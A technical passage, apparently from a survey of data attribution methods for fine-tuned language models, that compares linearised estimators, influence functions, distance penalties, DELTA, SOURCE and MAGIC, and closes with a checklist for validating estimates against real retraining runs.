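| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

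Modelling the right optimiser roughly doubles the correlation. This matters for the linearised estimator because its regression doesn't account for AdamW. Larger learning rates make the predictions worse. On Alpaca, the correlation falls to 0.28 at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$. Li and colleagues used a rate about eight times higher for their Alpaca experiments, though the two training recipes may differ in other ways. Predictions also got worse when more training followed the removed example, but Deng and colleagues showed this only for small networks on MNIST, where the ranking was nearly perfect for examples removed just before the end of training.

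Compression adds error too. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, applies the AdamW method to three models using only a sample of the gradient's entries. Increasing the sample from 512 to 8,192 entries per layer improved the correlation with retraining for all three. GradEx compresses the whole model's gradient to 100 numbers, which may be enough to compare large groups of tasks but is probably too few to rank individual examples.

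### Removing many examples at once

A developer is more likely to remove or repeat a group of examples than a single one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested such group changes on four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most strengthen, or most weaken, a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted those examples or doubled their weight, retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and tested the models throughout training.

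The results did not reliably follow the predictions. The effects were unstable, no better than those of changing random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

However, when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and rewrote the answers, the models' behaviour changed much more than when they rewrote random examples. The selected examples therefore had some influence on the behaviour, even though the scores didn't predict the effect of removing them. Part of the failure may be due to the measurement, because the influence scores predict changes in the probability of certain refusals, whereas the test measures how often the model declines to answer.

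Attribution methods have done better in tests on facts. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, reports that removing the examples these methods chose and retraining caused the largest changes in the models' factual predictions. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), the loss rose more after retraining from scratch without the samples chosen by the paper's method than without those chosen by keyword search or two other attribution methods.

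Small changes to an attribution method can make a large difference to its results. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, removed the highest-ranked documents from a fact-learning dataset, retrained, and measured the drop in accuracy. At the largest number of removals, the drop was 8% with standard TRAK and 40% with a version that used the gradient of the log-odds instead of the gradient of the usual loss. For EK-FAC, an influence function with a compact approximation of the curvature, making the same change and scoring each document by its ten most relevant words or word fragments increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

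The log-odds help because the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct word. If the model has learned a fact well and $p=0.99$, the gradient is a hundred times smaller than that of the log-odds, so the documents that taught the fact look unimportant. Yu and colleagues saw related failures when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. As the number of documents stating each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1.

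GradEx and Grad-TAG record gradients of the log-odds, but fitting the logistic regression reintroduces the factor $1-p$. If the joint checkpoint already assigns a fact high probability, they can therefore still miss the effect of removing every document that states it.

Removing top-ranked documents is also an easier test than the LDS. It only requires the most important examples to be near the top, while predicting the effects of random subsets requires the rest of the ranking to be right too. Facts suit this test because a few documents often contain all the evidence. In controlled retraining of GPT-2-type models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the most influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A general skill such as declining unanswerable questions probably depends on many examples, each with a small effect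 that others can replace, so a ranking of single examples is much less useful for predicting what happens when a developer removes a group.

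## Enforcing locality, or doing without it

If subset models end too far from the shared checkpoint, a developer can change the training to keep them closer or to make the network behave more linearly. Alternatively, the developer can use an attribution method that does not depend on a single set of weights.

### A penalty on distance

The most direct way to enforce locality is to add a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, to the training loss, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried eight values of $\lambda$ on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, and the table shows six of them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities predicted by the fine-tuned network and those predicted by its linearised counterpart. It is zero when the two agree.

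| $\lambda$ | CoLA distance | CoLA KL | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 KL | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

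Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 reduces the divergence by a third on CoLA and a fifth on SST-2, with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 50 brings the two models closer still, but lowers accuracy by five percentage points on CoLA and two on SST-2.

The divergence does not rise steadily with distance. On SST-2, removing the last of the penalty increases the weights' distance from 1.59 to 2.52, yet the divergence falls slightly. On CoLA, the divergence is higher at a distance of 0.40 than at 0.82. Each figure comes from a single point in training, so some of this may be noise. The trend is also much weaker than curvature would produce. On SST-2, the strongest penalty makes the distance 8.6 times smaller, which should make a curvature error about 74 times smaller, but the difference in outputs only fell from 2.79 to 1.71. This difference is a solution gap, so most of it may come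 from the two models settling on different weights.

The remaining divergence is also large. If the figures are averages per example, 0.32 is about the divergence between a network that gives one answer a probability of 99% and a linearised model that gives it 69%. If that answer is correct, the network's loss is 0.01 and the linearised model's is 0.37. Even the strongest penalty may therefore not bring the two models close enough to estimate subset losses.

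The penalty may do less than its strength suggests partly because Rahimi Afzal and colleagues apply it selectively. They switch it off whenever moving further from the start would still reduce the training loss, so that it never makes the fit worse. Suppose a network has one weight, starting at 0, and its training loss is $(1-z)^2$. With $\lambda=1$, an ordinary penalty stops the weight at $z=2/3$, where the pull towards 0 balances the pull towards 1. The loss would still fall if $z$ grew, so the selective rule drops the penalty, and training with small steps continues to $z=1$, as it would without a penalty. In real training, noisy gradients and large steps often carry weights too far, and the selective penalty acts on those weights.

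Unlike the selective penalty, the ordinary penalty gives the linearised problem exactly one minimum, so AdamW and gradient descent reach the same solution if they run to convergence. The regression can also use the same $\lambda$ as the fine-tuning, because random projection roughly preserves the length of any displacement built from the training gradients. Together, these properties remove much of the mismatch between the regression's solution and the result of training. However, the developer then has to train the final model with the penalty too, because otherwise the estimates describe a different model from the one that will be used.

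Freezing the early layers has the same drawback. In the branching-network study, the linearisation error was very small when the early layers were frozen, but the final model has to keep them frozen too and may learn less as a result.

### Improving the checkpoint

A developer can also improve the shared checkpoint and leave the subset models alone, so that the estimates still describe ordinary fine-tuning.

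In a preliminary experiment for the GradEx paper, Li and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation for the joint training, which reduced the error of the estimated losses by 23%. If this error is squared, as in their other results, the typical error fell by only about 12%, for example from 1.7% of the loss to 1.5%. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for a flatter minimum, which could help because errors in the estimated weights then change the loss less. It computes two gradients per step instead of one, but only during the joint training run.

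Another option is to train several checkpoints and average their estimates. Li and colleagues tested this with Grad-TAG on a graph network with 100 tasks. They compared the estimated loss for every pair of tasks with the result of actually training on that pair.

| Checkpoints | Relative squared error | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 130 times |
| 3 | 6.1% | 67 times |
| 5 | 5.7% | 45 times |
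| 9 | 5.4% | 27 times |

These figures roughly follow $5.2+1.8/M$, where $M$ is the number of checkpoints. Averaging reduces only the error that varies between checkpoints, including error from random projection, since each checkpoint gets its own projection matrix. About three quarters of the error seems to be common to all checkpoints. Curvature or noise in the true losses would have this effect. Because the measure is squared, an error of 5.2% means the estimates are typically off by about 23%.

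The ranking was better than these errors suggest. Li and colleagues also ranked tasks by how well they combine with a given task, and the estimated and true rankings correlated at 0.91 using one checkpoint and 0.96 using five. This is direct evidence that the method can order tasks correctly, but it comes from a three-layer graph network. The scores also probably average the losses of many subsets, which makes them easier to rank than single subsets.

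### Fine-tuning the linearised model itself

A more radical solution is to fine-tune and deploy the linearised model itself. This model is exactly linear in its weights however far they move from the checkpoint, so the estimator's first two premises no longer matter.

In 2020, Achille and colleagues proposed a version of this called linear-quadratic fine-tuning (LQF). They linearised a pretrained image classifier and replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error, which makes the training loss a quadratic function of the weights. They also changed the network's activation function and the optimiser. On most of the tasks they tried, LQF was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. Because the loss is quadratic, the developer can calculate the effect of leaving out any group of examples by solving a system of linear equations.

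More recent work on linearised fine-tuning mostly concerns task arithmetic, where developers add the weight displacements from several fine-tuned models to the pretrained weights to get one model that can do all the tasks. If the network is linear in its weights, the changes in its output add up too. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) compares linearised and ordinary fine-tuning on eight image-classification tasks. Adding the displacements at full strength gave an average accuracy of 77.4% with linearised fine-tuning and 32.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

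A linearised model needs a Jacobian–vector product for every output, which doubles the computation in both training and use. It also fits individual tasks less well because it can't learn new features. By our calculation from the accuracies that Sommariva and colleagues report before and after merging, the linearised models were roughly three to five percentage points less accurate on their own tasks than ordinary fine-tuned ones.

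Sommariva and colleagues' own method, DELTA, tries to avoid these costs by training an ordinary network to behave like a linearised one. It trains a linearised teacher and an ordinary student at the same time, both starting from the pretrained weights. The student learns the task and also learns to match the activations in the teacher's last hidden layer.

DELTA compares the student with the teacher partway along their displacements as well as at the end of training. Matching only at the end would not make the student linear, since a curve and a straight line can meet at one point. At each step, DELTA draws a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1, scales both displacements by $\alpha$, and penalises the difference in activations. The teacher's activations change in proportion to $\alpha$, so the student's must do the same to match them.

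DELTA also penalises movement in both models, but weights each direction by how much moving along it would change the outputs on a large reference dataset. For text, that dataset is 100,000 examples from C4, a collection of web pages. Unlike the plain distance penalty, this weighting lets a model move far in directions that hardly affect unrelated inputs.

To test for linearity, Sommariva and colleagues average the activations of models fine-tuned on different tasks and compare the result with the activations of a single model with their average weights. The two are equal if the network is linear. The test suits attribution well because it covers a region that contains models trained on different data. DELTA brings the difference close to zero, mostly because of the matching with the teacher. However, they do not divide the difference by how much fine-tuning changed the activations, and their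 histograms show that DELTA changes them less than ordinary fine-tuning does, so part of the improvement may reflect smaller changes.

Training with DELTA takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice as much memory, but the finished model is no slower to use. In experiments with T5-Base, that model was more accurate than its linearised teacher on all six language tasks. The DELTA paper does not test whether the method makes data attribution more accurate. A developer who tried it for attribution would again be attributing the behaviour of a differently trained model, so would need to train the final model with DELTA as well.

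### Several anchors along the training run

Other methods keep ordinary training but don't rely on a single checkpoint. One of these, SOURCE (Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse, 2024), divides the training run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and the curvature of the loss stay roughly constant within each.

This assumption gives a simple formula for the effect of one example. Suppose a segment has $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the loss has curvature $\sigma$ in some direction, and the example pulls the weights in that direction with strength $g$. By the end of the segment, the example has shifted the weights by about

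$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}\,g.$$

An ordinary influence function uses $g/\sigma$, which assumes that training has fully converged. With $\eta K=10$ and $\sigma=1$, it agrees with SOURCE. With $\sigma=0.01$, the influence function gives a shift of $100g$ while SOURCE gives $9.5g$, because 10 units of training time is far too little to converge in such a flat direction. SOURCE then multiplies each segment's shift by the factor $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ of every later segment, and adds up the contributions from all the segments.

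SOURCE therefore accounts for when the model saw an example and when training stopped. It estimates gradients and curvature at several saved checkpoints, so it takes several times as much computation as an influence function. It still assumes that the network changes little within a segment and that the change to the data is small. Bae and colleagues found that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, particularly when training stopped before convergence, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it usually scored below the linear surrogate.

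### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the approximation by calculating the exact derivative of the result with respect to the data. They give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means normal training and 0 means leaving the example out. If $f(w)$ is the target loss after training with weights $w$, MAGIC approximates it by

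$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla f(\mathbf 1)^\top(w-\mathbf 1),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of all ones. This is another first-order expansion, but in the weights of the data instead of the weights of the model. The network can be as nonlinear as it likes, and the fine-tuned model can end far from where it started.

To compute the derivative, MAGIC works backwards through the training run:

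1. Calculate how the target loss would respond to a small change in the final model weights.
2. Go back one training step. Calculate how each example in that step's batch affected the target loss through that step, and how the loss would respond to a change in the model weights just before it.
3. Repeat until the start of training, then add up each example's effects over all the steps.

The calculation follows the actual optimiser, including Adam's running averages, so it avoids the mismatch with AdamW that affects the regression. It needs the model weights at every step, and storing them all would take far too much space. MAGIC therefore uses the REPLAY algorithm, which saves only some checkpoints and, as *GUILD* (2026) describes, reruns the training steps between them to recover the other weights.

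MAGIC does far better than earlier methods when little of the training data changes. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B with LoRA on three instruction datasets, removed random sets of 1% of the examples, and retrained. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method 0.25. MAGIC also predicted the losses themselves well, not just their order.

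Part of this success comes from an easier evaluation. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so retraining on the same data gives the same model and no training noise lowers the score. We therefore can't compare 0.97 directly with scores from evaluations that vary the random seed. Fixing them also means that MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have changed. To estimate $f(S)$, which is an average over runs, the developer has to repeat the calculation with several seeds and average the results.

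MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of removed data grows towards 20%, the largest share they tested. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has one weight, starting at 0, and a single training example with loss $\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$ and data weight $w$. After $T$ steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5, the model weight is

$$\theta_T=1-(1-0.5w)^T.$$

After two steps of normal training, the model weight is 0.75 and its derivative with respect to $w$ is 0.5. MAGIC would therefore predict that leaving the example out gives $0.75-0.5=0.25$, but the true value is 0. After ten steps, the model weight is 0.999 and the derivative is only 0.01, so MAGIC would predict almost no change. Once the model has fully learned the example, making it count slightly less has hardly any effect, but removing it would still leave the model weight at 0. The derivatives are exact in both cases and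 the network is linear in its weight, so the error comes entirely from extrapolating to a large change in the data.

MAGIC can therefore handle a nonlinear network but only small changes to the data, while the linearised estimator, which fits a separate regression for each subset, can handle large changes but only if the network is nearly linear. In this example, a regression around the starting weight gives the correct answer of 0 when there is no data to fit. When a developer is choosing among 38 Alpaca tasks, a typical subset leaves out half the data, which is far outside the range in which Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC. MAGIC is better suited to refining a mixture that the developer has mostly settled on.

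Calculating each derivative takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. Ilyas and Engstrom count this compute per test example, so the total grows quickly as test examples are added. But a developer with one target task needs only the derivative of the average loss on that task, and a single calculation scores every training example. *GUILD* uses MAGIC this way to score the demonstrations from which a policy learns by imitation. For developers who need separate scores for many test queries, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes using a compression technique called sketching to recover all the derivatives together.

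The derivative is also useful only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a data weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first is often enough to make the rest of training smooth, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything the model learned in those steps. So this method, too, may require the developer to change how the model trains.

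### A check before relying on the estimates

Before using a linearised estimator to choose data, a developer can test it on a small number of real fine-tuning runs. For the 38 Alpaca tasks, 25 runs, each on about half the tasks, would take roughly 5% of the computation needed for forward selection with real training.

1. **Choose about 20 subsets like those the search will compare.** If the search starts with single tasks, some of the test subsets should be single tasks, because these may end furthest from the checkpoint.
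2. **Fine-tune a model on each subset exactly as for the final model.** Start from the pretrained weights, not from the joint checkpoint. With LoRA, use the same random initial values for $A$ in every run, including the joint training. Otherwise the displacement includes the difference between two random starting points.
3. **Measure the endpoint error on held-out examples of the target task.** Calculate the ratio $\rho$ defined earlier. A value near or above 1 means that the gradients are not helping.
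4. **Measure the solution gap in the same way.** Run the estimator on the same subsets. If $\hat h_S(x)$ is the output it estimates for example $x$, calculate

$$\rho_{\text{sol}}=\frac{\sum_x\left(h(x;\theta_S)-\hat h_S(x)\right)^2}{\sum_x\left(h(x;\theta_S)-h(x;\theta^\ast)\right)^2}.$$

5. **Compare the estimated and true losses.** Calculate their rank correlation, and compare the typical error with the spread of the true losses. Subtract the average error first, since it doesn't affect the ranking.
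6. **Repeat about five of the runs with a different order of the data.** The variation between repeats shows how much of the disagreement is due to noise in training.

Twenty subsets are enough to reveal a large endpoint error, but they give only a rough idea of the ranking. The rank correlation of a random ordering has a standard deviation of 0.23 with 20 subsets and 0.14 with 50. A correlation of 0.8 on 20 subsets is clearly better than chance, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a good estimator from a slightly better one.

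The two ratios help to locate a problem. If $\rho$ is large, the network is too nonlinear over the distance its weights moved, and a lower learning rate, a distance penalty or a different checkpoint may help. If $\rho$ is small but $\rho_{\text{sol}}$ is large, the expansion is accurate but the regression is finding the wrong weights. The developer can then try more projection dimensions, or use the same penalty in the regression and in fine-tuning. If both ratios are small and the ranking is still poor, the subsets probably differ too little for the estimator to separate them. Grouping the data into fewer, larger tasks would make the differences easier to detect.
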